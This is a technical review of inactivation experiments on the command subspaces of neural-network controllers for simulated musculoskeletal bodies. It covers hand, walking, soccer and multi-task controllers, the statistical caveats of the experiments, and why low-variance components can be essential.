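Replacing the commands with zero disturbs them 226 times as much, in squared terms, as replacing them with their mean. If performance collapses with zero but not with the mean, the controller needs a steady level of activation along this component but doesn't need to adjust it. Replacing the commands with values from random moments keeps both the mean and the variance, so a fall in performance shows that timing matters, or that the mistimed commands themselves do harm.

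For a repetitive task such as walking, another possible replacement is the component's average at the same point in the stride. This keeps the regular rhythm but removes departures from it, including the corrections the controller makes when a step goes wrong. A walker that stays upright with this replacement but falls with the overall mean depends on the component's rhythm but not on adjusting it from step to step.

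When components come from pooled tasks, the analyst must also choose which mean to use as the replacement value. The average command over 11 hand tasks may be a posture that suits none of them. If the analyst uses that average, part of the extra loss with pooled components may come from the posture rather than from the components' directions. Using the mean of the task being tested avoids this.

Finally, a projected command can fall outside the range that an actuator accepts. In the forearm example, the mean is (0.5, 0.3). If the controller computes the command (0.95, 0.95), keeping only the shared component gives (1.05, 0.85), but a muscle's activation can't exceed 1. Cutting the first value to 1.00 changes the difference between the muscles from 0.20 to 0.15. The difference was zero in the original command, so the cut restores a quarter of the variation that the projection removed. The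 analyst could instead shrink the whole deviation from the mean until the command fits, which gives (1.00, 0.80). This keeps the command within the subspace but weakens the component that was meant to be kept. An and colleagues don't specify their rule for such cases, which matter most in fast movements that drive muscles close to full activation or complete rest. It would help if researchers reported how often these cases occur.

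### Keeping and removing components

An and colleagues use CSI to keep the top components, but other designs can use the same recording. In the table below, uᵢ is a single component and Qₖ contains k randomly chosen orthogonal directions.

| Design | Command sent | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top k | m + UₖUₖᵀ(a − m) | Whether the top k are sufficient |
| Remove one component | a − uᵢuᵢᵀ(a − m) | Whether it is necessary while all the others remain |
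| Remove the top k | a − UₖUₖᵀ(a − m) | Whether the top k are necessary as a group |
| Keep a random subspace | m + QₖQₖᵀ(a − m) | Whether the top k do better than other sets of the same size |
| Disturb another component equally | The chosen component intact, another one shrunk | Whether the loss depends on direction or only on size |

A set of components is sufficient for a controller if the controller still succeeds with only those components, and necessary if it fails without them. A set can be sufficient without being necessary, because the remaining components may be sufficient too. Keeping only the top k components therefore can't show that the controller depends on those in particular. Removing them and keeping the rest can show this, if the controller then fails. If it still succeeds, the rest are sufficient.

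If a controller fails when only the top k components are active, it needs at least one of the other M − k components, but the result doesn't identify which. Removing those components one at a time may identify it.

The random subspaces are a control. On average, a random 12-dimensional subspace of the 39 dimensions retains 12/39, or 31%, of the variance, far less than the top 12 dimensions retain. If controllers perform about as well in random subspaces as in the top 12 dimensions, the number of dimensions matters more than which ones the analyst keeps. The comparison should use many random subspaces, because some will include an important direction by chance.

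The last design tests the premise of equal sensitivity, but only if both disturbances change the commands by the same amount. Suppose removing a component with variance 0.02 makes a controller fail, and the analyst wants to disturb the first component, with variance 0.90, equally. Multiplying the first component's deviations by 0.989 lowers its variance by 0.02, but the mean squared change in the commands is only about 0.0001, compared with 0.02 for removing the small component. Multiplying the deviations by 0.85 instead gives a mean squared change of about 0.02. If the controller tolerates this but not the removal of the small component, it is more sensitive along the small one.

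### Actuators that can replace each other

Removing dimensions one at a time can miss a dependence completely. Consider a body that tends to topple. Let x be its lean, and suppose that without any control the lean grows by 20% at each step. Two actuators can each push the body back, and the controller sends both of them the command −0.4x. The next lean is then

1.2x − 0.4x − 0.4x = 0.4x.

The body starts each run leaning by 1, to the left or right equally often. The run succeeds if the lean is below 0.2 after ten steps. Both commands average zero over many runs, so replacing one with its mean switches that actuator off.

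| Working actuators | Next lean | Lean after ten steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4x | 0.0001 | Success |
| Either one | 0.8x | 0.11 | Success |
| Neither | 1.2x | 6.2 | Failure |

Removing either actuator alone doesn't change the success rate, but removing both reduces it from 100% to zero. When one actuator is missing, feedback compensates because the lean shrinks more slowly, so the controller keeps sending larger commands to the other. If the run continues until the body is upright, those commands add up to 2.0, compared with 0.67 when both actuators work. The network's weights stay the same, and it doesn't need to detect that an actuator is missing.

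PCA would handle this case well. The two commands are perfectly correlated, so they form a single component, and removing it would reveal the dependence. But if each actuator also varies strongly for another purpose, such as moving a second joint, the components will follow those separate movements. Each component then contains part of the balancing command, and removing them one at a time again fails to reveal the dependence.

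A curve of performance against k, the number of top components kept, gives the right count here but may mislead about which components matter. Performance jumps when the first of the two is added and stays flat when the second is added, so the first appears essential and the second unnecessary. Adding them in the opposite order would reverse this. One remedy is to average each component's contribution over many random orders. This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, would assign each of the two half of the success.

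Testing pairs is more direct, but the number of tests grows quickly, from 741 pairs among 39 components to 41,905 among 290. Even testing every pair would miss three components that can replace one another.

The same controller can also need both actuators. If the lean grows by 50% at each step without correction, the two actuators together still shrink it to 0.7x, but either one alone lets it grow to 1.1x. Removing either actuator now causes failure, so the two separate losses add up to 200% of normal performance. The controller's rule is identical in both cases, so you can't tell from its weights alone whether it depends on one particular actuator, on either or on both.

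### Measuring the loss

In the toppling example, removing one actuator makes the body's final lean about a thousand times as large, but the success rate doesn't show this loss because the lean is still within the limit. With a limit of 0.1, removing either actuator alone would have counted as a failure.

Published criteria are often stricter than this for one aspect of the task and looser for another. In tests of the KINESIS walking controller, *Reinforcement learning-based motion imitation for physiologically plausible musculoskeletal motor control* (2025) counts an attempt to walk to a target as successful if the body ends within 0.1 metres of it. A penalty kick succeeds only if the ball goes in and the body is still standing. For copying recorded motion, the markers on the body need only stay within 0.5 metres of the recording on average. If removing a component shifts the body by 12 centimetres,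 the controller could therefore fail the walking task but still pass the motion-copying task.

Measuring reward may lead to yet another conclusion. The reward for walking to a target has two parts, one for progress at each step and one for being within 0.1 metres of the target. A walker that starts a metre away and stops 12 centimetres short earns 88% of the available progress reward and none of the second part. How far its total reward falls depends mainly on the weights of the two parts, which the designers chose to help training.

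An unreviewed student project at EPFL shows that a controller can earn substantial reward without succeeding at its task. In *Exploring the transition from novice to expert in RL policies*, Gabouj, Ben Haj Hmida and Boussofara trained a new network on the Baoding-ball task after compressing its internal signals to 40 components. The network earned an average reward of 485, about half the expert's 990, but in simulation the hand mostly held the balls and failed to rotate them properly. The students estimate that holding alone earns a reward of about 400.

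Success rate does not measure effort. Wang and colleagues report that in the second phase of the table-tennis competition, one team returned 60% of the balls with an average effort score of 0.13, while another returned 61% with a score of 0.85. If removing a component changed a single controller's results from the first team's to the second's, its success rate would not fall, but its effort score would rise more than sixfold. Some components may exist mainly to save effort, and detecting a controller's dependence on them requires a measure that includes effort.

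The range of test conditions matters just as much. One team in the same competition scored 96% in the first phase, which used simpler conditions, and 1% in the second, where the incoming balls varied more. A component that only helps the controller adjust to unfamiliar balls could seem dispensable if it were inactivated only under the first phase's conditions.

Rare failures are the hardest to measure. If removing a component lowers a walker's success rate from 99% to 98%, the walker falls twice as often, but most analysts would call the component unnecessary because the walker keeps 99% of its normal performance. Detecting this difference reliably takes about 2,300 episodes with the component and as many without it. If the walker needs the component only to recover from a stumble that happens in one episode in 200, 61% of 100-episode tests will contain no stumble at all. Pushing the walker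 in every episode would reveal the dependence in far fewer episodes, but it would measure how the walker copes with pushes rather than how often it falls in ordinary walking.

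## What inactivation experiments have found

Mathis's group at EPFL has reported control subspace inactivation (CSI) experiments in four papers since 2024. In all four, controllers needed more components than expected from explained variance, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the task. The controllers described here were frozen.

| Study | Simulated body | Muscles | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
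| Chiappa and colleagues | Hand | 39 | Rotating two Baoding balls |
| Wang and colleagues | Legs with trunk | 290 | Penalty kick |
| Simos and colleagues | Legs | 80 | Walking to a target |
| An and colleagues | Hand | 39 | Eleven hand tasks |

### Rotating two balls in the palm

Chiappa and colleagues first tested their winning network from the 2022 MyoChallenge, which they had trained in 32 stages. The network is recurrent, so each command depends on earlier observations as well as the current one.

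The controller's training did not explicitly favour low-dimensional solutions, yet the hand moved in a small number of kinematic synergies, consistent with human data. But when Chiappa and colleagues inactivated parts of the control signal, they found that more dimensions contributed to performance than a traditional synergy analysis suggested.

The two results are compatible because kinematic synergies describe the hand's joint angles, not its muscle commands, so counting synergies can't show how many command dimensions the controller needs.

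An and colleagues later ran CSI on Baoding specialists from the same winning solution and on specialists for seven other hand tasks. Performance rose with the number of components much as it did for the multi-task network described below. This repeat came from the same laboratory, so it isn't an independent replication, but it makes it less likely that the earlier result was an accident of one round of tests.

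### A penalty kick with 290 muscles

Wang and colleagues give exact counts for a soccer controller, the EPFL team's winning entry in MyoChallenge 2025. The team started from KINESIS, trained it to walk to the ball, and then rewarded it for the ball's speed towards the goal. Because the competition supplied different observations, they trained a second network to copy the first one's muscle commands. In the first phase of the competition, with a stationary goalkeeper, the controller scored in all 100 trials. In the second phase, where the starting position varied and most goalkeepers moved, it scored in 32% of trials.

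To analyse the commands, the team recorded 1,000 episodes and ran PCA on the combined data. The first 50 components explained 95.03% of the variance, but under CSI the controller needed at least 120 to reach 95% of its normal performance. Components 51 to 120 together explain at most 4.97% of the variance, an average of about 0.07% each at most, compared with an average of 1.9% each for the first 50.

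The paper lists 290 muscles for this body, 80 in the legs and 210 in the trunk, but its analysis refers to a 292-dimensional signal without explaining the two extra dimensions. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, since 120 is about 41% of either number.

A more important limitation is that the paper reports only where the two curves reach 95%. With 50 components, the controller might still achieve 90% of its normal performance, in which case the variance dimension would only slightly underestimate how many components it needs. Or the controller might fail immediately, which would make the variance dimension useless as a guide.

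Wang and colleagues also don't define performance for this analysis or report how many episodes they tested at each count. They recorded 1,000 episodes, but those were for PCA. If performance means the share of penalties scored, chance could affect the count. The network trained as a copy had a goal rate of 34%, and 95% of that is 32.3%. Over 1,000 test episodes, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points, so a controller whose true goal rate was still 34% would score below 32.3% in about 12% of tests. With 100 episodes per test, it would do so in about 38%.

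Chance variation in individual tests is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 50 and 120 components. If the controller had recovered by 50 components and the team had tested every tenth count from 50 to 110, all seven tests would have had to come out low by chance. The probability of that is less than one in a million with 1,000 episodes per test, and about one in a thousand with 100 episodes.

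An overestimate of normal performance is more worrying, because it makes every restricted test look worse. If the true goal rate is 34%, the rate measured over 100 episodes will be 39% or higher about one time in six. The 95% line would then be at 37% or above, and an undamaged controller would fall below it in at least three-quarters of 100-episode tests. These errors would be much smaller if the team tested against the stationary goalkeeper, against which the controller scored every time. Without these details, 120 is best read as a rough figure.

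Goal rate is also an imprecise measure of control. The controller did not observe the goalkeeper's state, so whether a well-struck ball went in depended partly on where the goalkeeper was.

It is also unclear which version of the controller the team analysed. They fine-tuned the copy by reinforcement learning, which substantially reduced its energy use but left its goal rate at about 34%. Fine-tuning therefore changed the commands without increasing the goal rate, and it may have changed the variance dimension too.

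Comparing the copying stage with the restriction to 50 components suggests that the size of a change to the commands is a poor guide to its effect. The copy's muscle activations differed from the original controller's by a mean squared error of about 0.019, yet the copy scored more often (34% compared with 25%). Keeping only 50 components removes 4.97% of the variance, which is at most 0.012 per muscle on average, because a signal between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. If both figures are on the 0-to-1 activation scale, the restriction changed the commands less than the copying did, but only the restriction lowered performance. The comparison is rough because the copy trained on the results of its own commands and could adjust to its errors.

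### Walking to a target

Simos and colleagues had already run a similar experiment on the legs-only version of the KINESIS controller, using a body model with 80 muscles and a rigid upper body. In each trial, the controller had five seconds to walk to a random point in a two-by-two-metre area, and the trial ended early if the pelvis dropped below 0.7 metres.

Fairly few components explained a large share of the variance, as in many studies of human muscles, but under CSI, performance recovered only with many more. Simos and colleagues conclude that "almost all dimensions are required" for success.

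The confidence intervals are based on 300 trials. If performance is the success rate, the margin is about ±2.5 percentage points near 95% success and ±5.7 points near 50%. That is precise enough to distinguish a walker that usually fails from one that usually succeeds, but not to decide whether the controller needs the last few components, each of which may change the success rate by a point or less. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the leading components alone are insufficient, but it can't show exactly how many components the controller could do without.

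As a share of the muscles, the walker seems to need far more components than the soccer controller, which needed 41%. Part of the difference comes from the criteria, because Simos and colleagues looked for full performance and Wang and colleagues for 95% of it. The bodies also differ. The soccer body's trunk has 210 muscles for 18 degrees of freedom, nearly 12 for each, while the legs have 80 for 28, about three for each. With so many muscles acting on the same joints, many different commands to the trunk probably have almost the same effect, so the soccer controller could lose a larger share of them. Restricting the leg and trunk commands separately would test this explanation, but neither paper reports doing this.

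The walking result shows that, at least in simulated controllers, the gap between variance and performance also appears in the legs. This bears on Yan and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the hand might be an exception because its movements have more dimensions than those of other body parts.

### One network for eleven hand tasks

The largest set of tests used Arnold, a network that An and colleagues trained to copy specialists on 14 tasks. Arnold is a transformer, a type of neural network that can process any number of vectors. It represents each sensory input, such as the length of the right soleus (a calf muscle), by a vector built from the last six readings and learned vectors for the words "right", "soleus", "muscle" and "length". A vocabulary of 214 such elements covers all the inputs and outputs. The network also receives one vector for each muscle in the current body and returns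 one activation for each. The same 4.45 million parameters can therefore control an elbow with six muscles or legs with 80. Averaged over the 14 tasks, the finished network achieved about 105% of the specialists' performance.

The frozen CSI tests used the 11 tasks that involve the hand alone. Performance was again relative to the specialist, and the specialists themselves varied a good deal in how much of the time they met the target:

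| Hand task | Specialist's time on target |
|---|---|
| Reaching with the index, middle, ring or little finger | 92–96% |
| Reaching with the thumb | 48% |
| Turning a die | 70% |
| Turning a pen | 65% |
| Rotating two balls at a fixed speed, clockwise or counter-clockwise | 92–96% |
| Rotating balls of varied size and weight at varied speeds | 64% |
| The same, with varied starting positions | 54% |

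The controller reached full performance with relatively few components when they were computed from the task being tested, particularly in finger reaching. It needed substantially more when the components were pooled from all 11 tasks. Explained variance underestimated the number it needed in both cases. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) gave the same pattern as PCA.

This result is less extreme than the one for walking. An and colleagues conclude both that the commands for a single task are low-dimensional and that variance analysis underestimates how many dimensions the controller needs. Both can be true. For example, if variance analysis gave five components but performance depended on 12, the controller would need more than twice as many dimensions as variance analysis suggested, but still less than a third of the number of muscles in the hand (39).

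PCA and NMF agree, so the gap probably does not come from a peculiarity of PCA, such as its use of negative weights. But both methods choose directions that reconstruct the recorded commands well, regardless of how they affect performance. Choosing directions for performance might yield a smaller set. When An and colleagues retrained a controller within a restricted subspace, it did need fewer dimensions in some tasks.

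An and colleagues plot each task separately but also report an average over all 11 tasks. Five of the tasks are finger reaching and four are ball rotation, so the average mostly reflects two kinds of movement. If the five reaching tasks have recovered completely and the other six have reached only 80%, the average is 89%. An engineer who cares about the pen or the die will learn more from the curve for that task.

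Some of the curves are also less precise than others. In thumb reaching, the controller usually either solves an episode quickly or doesn't solve it at all. With a normal success rate of 48%, 100 all-or-nothing episodes give a standard error of 5 percentage points, or about 10% of normal performance, so a single test of that length can't reliably detect a 5% loss.

### Why pooled components need a higher count

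A controller may need more pooled components than task-specific ones even if it relies on the same directions throughout. Suppose it performs two equally long tasks with the same mean command. Its commands vary independently along four directions, two in each task, and each task requires both of its directions.

| Direction | Variance in task A | Variance in task B | Pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|
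| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Task A requires only its own first two components. In the pooled ranking, however, the controller needs all four components to perform task A, because direction 2, which the task requires, comes last. Including task B places two other directions ahead of direction 2 but doesn't change what task A requires.

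Choosing components by explained variance also fails here. The first three pooled components hold 1.15 of the total variance of 1.20, or 96%. An analyst using the usual 95% threshold would keep only those three and lose direction 2, and the controller would then fail task A. The extra components Arnold needed with pooled data are therefore evidence that the tasks vary along different directions, not that any one task requires more dimensions than its own curve suggests.

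### Comparing the subspaces directly

An and colleagues also compared the command subspaces without running the controller again. They used two measures from an earlier study of human hand movement, the principal angle difference (PAD) and the projected variance difference (PVD).

The PAD measures the angles between subspaces. If the columns of matrices U and V are the first k components of tasks A and B, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of k principal angles. The smallest angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is between the closest pair perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means the two directions are perpendicular.

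The PVD measures how well the components of one task explain the variance in another. If C is the covariance matrix of the commands in task B, the components of task A retain a share of its variance equal to

tr(UᵀCU) / tr(C),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Task B's own first k components always retain at least as much, and a large shortfall means that task A's components are a poor substitute.

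The two measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the commands in both tasks share a first component that holds 97% of the variance, but their second components, which hold the remaining 3%, are perpendicular. With k = 2, the principal angles are 0° and 90°, and the second angle makes the subspaces look very different. Yet task A's components retain 97% of task B's variance. Using both measures guards against mistaking a difference in minor components for a difference in the main ones, or the reverse.

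Both are informative mainly for small k. Two 25-dimensional subspaces of a 39-dimensional space must share at least 11 dimensions, no matter how different the tasks are, and at k = 39 both subspaces are the whole space.

By both measures, pairs of tasks differed far more than pairs of controllers on the same task, whether the controllers were separately trained versions of Arnold, Arnold and a specialist, or Arnold and a network trained on a single task. An and colleagues conclude that Arnold found a suitable solution for each task and did not develop a universal set of muscle synergies.

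The difference between tasks is convincing, but imitation is a simpler explanation for the similarity between controllers. Arnold and the single-task networks both learned by minimising the squared difference between their commands and a specialist's. A network that copies another's commands accurately will also have nearly the same command subspace. Arnold's later refinement by reinforcement learning started from this copy. The comparison therefore can't show that independently trained controllers would arrive at the same subspaces. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* gives reason to doubt that they would, because its walking controllers used their muscles in clearly different ways when trained with different objectives.

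The same problem limits the test with smaller networks. To test whether Arnold used separate subspaces only because it had enough capacity to store a separate solution for each task, An and colleagues trained three smaller versions, with about 891,000, 386,000 and 104,000 parameters, or 20%, 9% and 2% of the original. These kept much of their performance on all but the most complex tasks, and their subspaces still differed between tasks but not between controllers, so task-specific commands don't require a large network. But the small networks also learned to copy the specialists, so they could succeed only by reproducing the specialists' task-specific commands. A small network free to find its own solution might share more between tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of shared synergies may result from the training method as well as from the tasks.

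An and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer by reinforcement learning alone, with no specialist to copy. It did poorly on most difficult tasks but reached 90–94% of specialist performance in reaching with four of the five fingers. Comparing its subspaces on those reaching tasks with Arnold's could separate the two explanations. If they matched, copying couldn't be the explanation.

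### Why an audit covers only the tasks it tested

An engineer might use CSI to decide which action dimensions to remove or limit, but the result may not apply to another task, even if the controller's weights stay the same. Suppose the engineer tests a controller for the joint with two opposing muscles on a bracing task, in which the controller varies the activation shared by both muscles but keeps the difference between them constant. Restricting the commands to the shared direction has no effect, so the engineer concludes that the difference direction can be removed. If the controller must then swing the limb, it has to vary the difference to change the torque. Under the same restriction, the torque stays constant and the limb can't follow the target.

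The audit was correct for bracing, but it tested only the commands used in bracing, and swinging uses others. Sensitivity along a direction can also change between tasks, because the same command error has different effects when the hand is empty and when it is balancing two balls.

Arnold's results suggest that this is a practical problem, since the subspaces differed so much between tasks. An and colleagues did not test it directly, because they restricted each task to its own components or to pooled ones and did not run one task with the components of another. Testing every ordered pair of the 11 hand tasks at a single cut-off would take 110 tests. At 100 episodes each, that is 11,000 episodes, about an eighth of the number they needed for their PCA curves.

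To use one restriction for several tasks, an engineer could combine the subspaces each task needs. Unlike pooled PCA, this protects directions that matter in one task but have little variance overall. But it may leave very little to remove. If each of the 11 tasks needed four dimensions and none overlapped, they would need 44 in total, more than the hand's 39.

An audit's results may not hold under harder conditions in the same task either, as with the table-tennis balls described earlier. In Arnold's harder ball-rotation tasks, for example, the balls weigh from 30 to 300 grams, so an audit with standard balls could miss commands needed to rotate the heavy ones.

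An inactivation result for one controller does not carry over to a different controller for the same task. Simos and colleagues trained a network to walk to a target without first teaching it to imitate human motion. It learned to stand and move towards the target by keeping one leg stiff on the ground and pushing with the other. KINESIS walks to the same targets with both legs moving in a regular cycle. Components that are essential to one of these gaits may have no role in the other.

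A network can learn something general even when its command subspaces are separate. After training on ten tasks, Arnold couldn't perform four new ones without further training, but it learned them considerably faster than a network that started from random weights. An and colleagues suggest that any general strategies may lie earlier in the path from senses to muscles. An audit of the commands would not detect them there.

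### Four papers with much in common

The four papers are far from independent samples of learned controllers. All four depend on one laboratory's analysis, because even the penalty-kick paper, which has authors at many institutions, has an inactivation experiment that comes from the EPFL team. The controllers are also related, since the soccer controller was developed from KINESIS, and Arnold learned to walk by copying KINESIS and to rotate balls by copying the 2022 winner.

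The experiments also all use bodies from MyoSuite, a library of musculoskeletal models that runs on the physics engine MuJoCo. Real tendons stretch, which smooths rapid changes in force, but MyoSuite's tendons don't, so small, fast variations in a command might matter less in a real limb than in these models. A different model of muscle force could raise or lower the counts.

The experiments all use much the same method. The three later papers report no tests with random subspaces or with single components removed, so they don't show which low-variance components the controllers need.

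Other groups could begin to answer these open questions without training new controllers. Three teams from outside EPFL took the top places in the table-tennis track of MyoChallenge 2025, and Wang and colleagues list public code for all three entries. Running CSI on those controllers would test whether the gap between variance and performance also appears in controllers that the EPFL group did not build, although the simulator would be the same.

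## Why components with little variance can decide performance

The loss from removing a component depends on how sensitive performance is to it as well as on its variance, so a component with 2% of the variance can account for most of the loss.

### Variance times sensitivity

Imagine a controller that always sends the best command available. Its performance is at a peak, where the slope is zero, so the loss from a small change δ to the command depends on how sharply performance curves downwards:

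loss ≈ ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per actuator. For simplicity, we assume H is the same in every situation.

Inactivating component i removes zᵢ, the command's deviation from its mean along the direction uᵢ. The change is therefore δ = −zᵢuᵢ, and it costs ½zᵢ²uᵢᵀHuᵢ. Over many situations, zᵢ² averages out to the component's variance λᵢ. If sᵢ = uᵢᵀHuᵢ is the sensitivity along the component, the average cost of removing it is

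costᵢ ≈ ½λᵢsᵢ.

Suppose the three-actuator controller from the earlier example of variance thresholds is 200 times as sensitive along its third component as along the others.

| Component | Variance | Sensitivity | Cost of removal | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.45 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 200 | 2.00 | 80% |

Principal components are uncorrelated, so under this formula the losses from removing several of them add up. Holding the controller at its mean command removes all of them and loses 2.49. Restoring the first two components brings back 98% of the variance but recovers only 0.49 of that loss. The smallest component accounts for the remaining 2.00, about 80% of the total.

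Ranking components by variance gives the right order when the sensitivities are roughly equal. If all three sensitivities were 1, the performance losses would be 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01. The third component overtakes the second once performance is more than four times as sensitive to it. An engineer with identical motors doing similar jobs may have good reason to expect smaller differences in sensitivity.

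The loss in performance doesn't depend on the choice of units, because a change of unit that multiplies a command's variance by 100 also divides its sensitivity by 100, and the two effects cancel. But when actuators vary together, rescaling them changes the directions that PCA finds.

### Where the formula fails

The formula holds only for small changes. A walker can't do worse than fall, so its loss is limited, while ½λs can grow indefinitely. For example, let the chance of success be exp(−½sz²), where z is the deviation from the best command. If the deviations are normally distributed, removing only the first, second or third component lowers the success rate by 0.27, 0.04 or 0.55, respectively. The order is the same as in the table, but the loss from removing the third component is now only about twice the loss from removing the first, compared with more than four times under the formula.

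A success criterion with a tolerance can cause the opposite error. If an attempt succeeds whenever the command is within 0.3 of the ideal, performance is flat around its peak, so the formula predicts no loss. But if the ideal command varies from attempt to attempt with a standard deviation of 0.2, a command held at the mean will fall outside the tolerance in about 13% of attempts.

The formula also assumes that the controller is at an optimum. If it isn't, performance has a slope as well as a curvature, and removing a component may help. If the ideal correction is 0.10 and the controller overshoots with 0.25, the error is 0.15 with the correction and 0.10 without it. Under a squared-error loss, removal helps whenever the correction is more than twice the ideal size or has the wrong sign. Trained controllers often fall short of an optimum. An and colleagues trained a multi-task network to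 copy specialist controllers, and it slightly outperformed them on average, so at least some of the specialists could have done better.

### Why a vital correction can be small

The derivation above treats each situation as given. In a closed loop, removing a component now also changes the situations the controller meets later.

Consider a controller with two commands. The first follows a sine wave of amplitude 1, like the rhythm of a walk, and has a variance of 0.5. The second, u, keeps an error x close to zero. Without control, the error grows by 20% at each step, and a random push with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds to it:

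x′ = 1.2x + u + noise.

The controller sends u = −1.2x, which cancels the old error and leaves only the latest push. The error therefore has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the correction has a standard deviation of 0.012, or a variance of 0.000144. The sine wave accounts for 0.5 / 0.500144, or 99.97%, of the command variance, so even keeping just enough components to explain 99.9% of the variance would discard the correction.

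If the analyst holds u at its mean of zero and the error starts at zero, the error's variance after n steps is

0.0001 × (1.44ⁿ − 1) / 0.44.

Its standard deviation is 0.09 after 10 steps and 0.58 after 20 steps. It passes 1 after about 23 steps (less than 0.8 seconds at 30 steps per second) and reaches 3.6 after 30 steps.

The correction is small because the controller cancels each push before it can grow. If it paused for ten steps, its next correction would typically be about 0.11, nine times the usual size. A recording of normal runs contains no such pauses, so it doesn't show what the small corrections prevent.

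Smaller pushes would make the correction look even less important. With pushes a tenth as large, the variance of u falls by a factor of 100, but without u the error's standard deviation still passes 1, at about step 36 instead of step 23. Training with a heavy effort penalty could also cut the variance of u by more than two-thirds without making u any less necessary. Among corrections of the form u = −kx that keep the error bounded, the lowest command variance is 0.000044, at k ≈ 0.37.

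Measuring sensitivity by disturbing a command would also miss this dependence. Adding random noise to u with the same variance as u itself raises the standard deviation of the error from 0.010 to 0.016, because the controller corrects the extra error at the next step. Removing u changes the command by the same amount at first, but the controller can then no longer correct the errors that follow. In an unstable loop, ½λs with the sensitivity measured by adding noise can therefore underestimate the loss by an arbitrarily large amount.

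Whether such a correction matters depends on the body's own dynamics. If the error had instead shrunk by 20% at each step without control, the controller would cancel it with u = −0.8x, a command whose variance is again tiny. Removing that command would raise the standard deviation of the error only from 0.010 to 0.017. Walking is closer to the unstable case, since a body that starts to topple usually keeps falling. This may partly explain why the 80-muscle walking controller tested at EPFL needed almost all its components, but confirming it would require identifying which of the removed commands corrected the balance.

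### Critical moments, strong actuators and cancelling commands

Some commands have little variance because the controller uses them only briefly. The soccer task in Wang and colleagues' paper requires a long approach and then a precisely timed kick. In a 150-step attempt, one component might be 0.5 for the three steps of the kick and zero otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.0049. A component that follows a sine wave between −0.5 and 0.5 throughout the approach has a variance of 0.125, about 26 times as much, although both peak at 0.5. Holding the kick component at its mean of 0.01 removes the kick. Doubling the length of the approach would halve the kick component's variance, but the task would still require the kick.

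A powerful actuator may need only small commands, so its commands can matter even if they vary little. In the table-tennis task, suppose each of the 273 muscle commands has a variance of 0.04 and each of the two pelvis commands has a variance of 0.0025, which is a standard deviation of 0.05. The pelvis commands then account for less than 0.05% of the total variance. But if a command of 1 moves the pelvis by a metre, each pelvis command typically shifts the whole upper body by 5 centimetres. Without these shifts, the player could miss balls to one side unless the trunk and arm made up the distance.

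Large commands may also cancel out, as when two opposing muscles activate together. Changes in the commands to muscles on the same side of a joint can cancel too, if one muscle pulls harder while the other pulls less. Suppose two equally strong muscles on the same side receive the commands 0.3 + c + d and 0.3 − c + d. Their combined pull varies only with d. If c has a variance of 0.01 and d has a variance of 0.0001, then c accounts for 99% of the command variance but has no effect on the joint's torque, and d causes all the variation in torque with the remaining 1%.

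*Burden, Bounty, or Bliss?* (2026) trains a controller for a body with 700 muscles, which together produce 85 generalised forces, one force or torque for each way the body can move. Any linear map from 700 numbers to 85 sends at least 615 independent directions to zero, so at any given moment, small changes to the commands along at least 615 of the 700 dimensions leave the forces unchanged. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* reports near-identical walks with different muscle activity, which suggests that trained controllers do vary their commands along such dimensions.

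*Burden, Bounty, or Bliss?* also exploits it during training. For one group of muscles at a time, the method calculates how a small change in each muscle's excitation would alter the forces, then concentrates exploration on the combinations of changes that alter them least. PCA applied to commands recorded during such training could easily rank these directions near the top, even though they barely affect the forces.

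### Minimal intervention

This exploration method borrows from a theory of human movement. People repeat a movement reliably without reproducing its details. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, argued that an optimal controller would do the same, because it corrects a deviation from the average movement only if the deviation interferes with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation gains nothing and can do harm, because noise in the motor system grows with the size of the command and larger commands usually take more effort.

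Their derivation uses the cost-to-go, which is the total cost still to be expected if the controller acts optimally from the current state onwards. A deviation Δx is redundant if it leaves the cost-to-go unchanged. Let g be the slope of the cost-to-go at the displaced state. To the order of their approximation,

increase in cost = Δxᵀg,

correction = ΔxᵀBZ⁻¹Bᵀg.

B describes how the commands move the body, and Z combines the effort they take with the harm done by the noise they add. If g is zero, the deviation carries no penalty and the controller does not correct it. In general, the two quantities are positively correlated, so the controller resists deviations that lead to states with higher penalties.

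Since this analysis covers only small deviations, Todorov and Jordan also generated 100 random control problems with linear dynamics and computed near-optimal controllers for them. At every time step, the controllers made stronger corrections to deviations that the task penalized more, and the state varied less in those directions.

One of their simulations shows how the task determines which direction varies most. Two points start 20 centimetres apart and have to stop at the same place, which can be anywhere. They always stop close together, but the place varies considerably between trials. In a second version, the midpoint between them has to stop at zero, and the midpoint hardly varies while the distance between the points does. The body is the same in both versions, but the variance is smallest in the direction that the task constrains.

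The argument is about the state of the body, and it has different implications for commands. An optimal controller lets the body drift along irrelevant directions and sends no corrections there, so the commands for those directions have no variance. Todorov and Jordan point out that researchers typically interpret such an unused part of the command space as evidence for synergies. Along relevant directions, the controller keeps deviations small, often with small commands. In this ideal case, even a command component with very little variance is useful, because the controller avoids useless variation, which would add noise and effort. Large commands that cancel out would also add noise and effort, so finding them in a trained controller suggests that the controller is not optimal in this sense, or that the variation serves another purpose such as stiffness.

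In *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021) applied the same idea to the moments before a movement. They simulated a motor cortex of 200 neurons that drives the two joints of an arm, and disturbed its activity just before a reach. Among disturbances of equal size, some distorted the hand's path, some changed the neurons' later activity but cancelled out before reaching the joints, and some faded away. The activity patterns that affected the movement had an effective dimension of only about eight.

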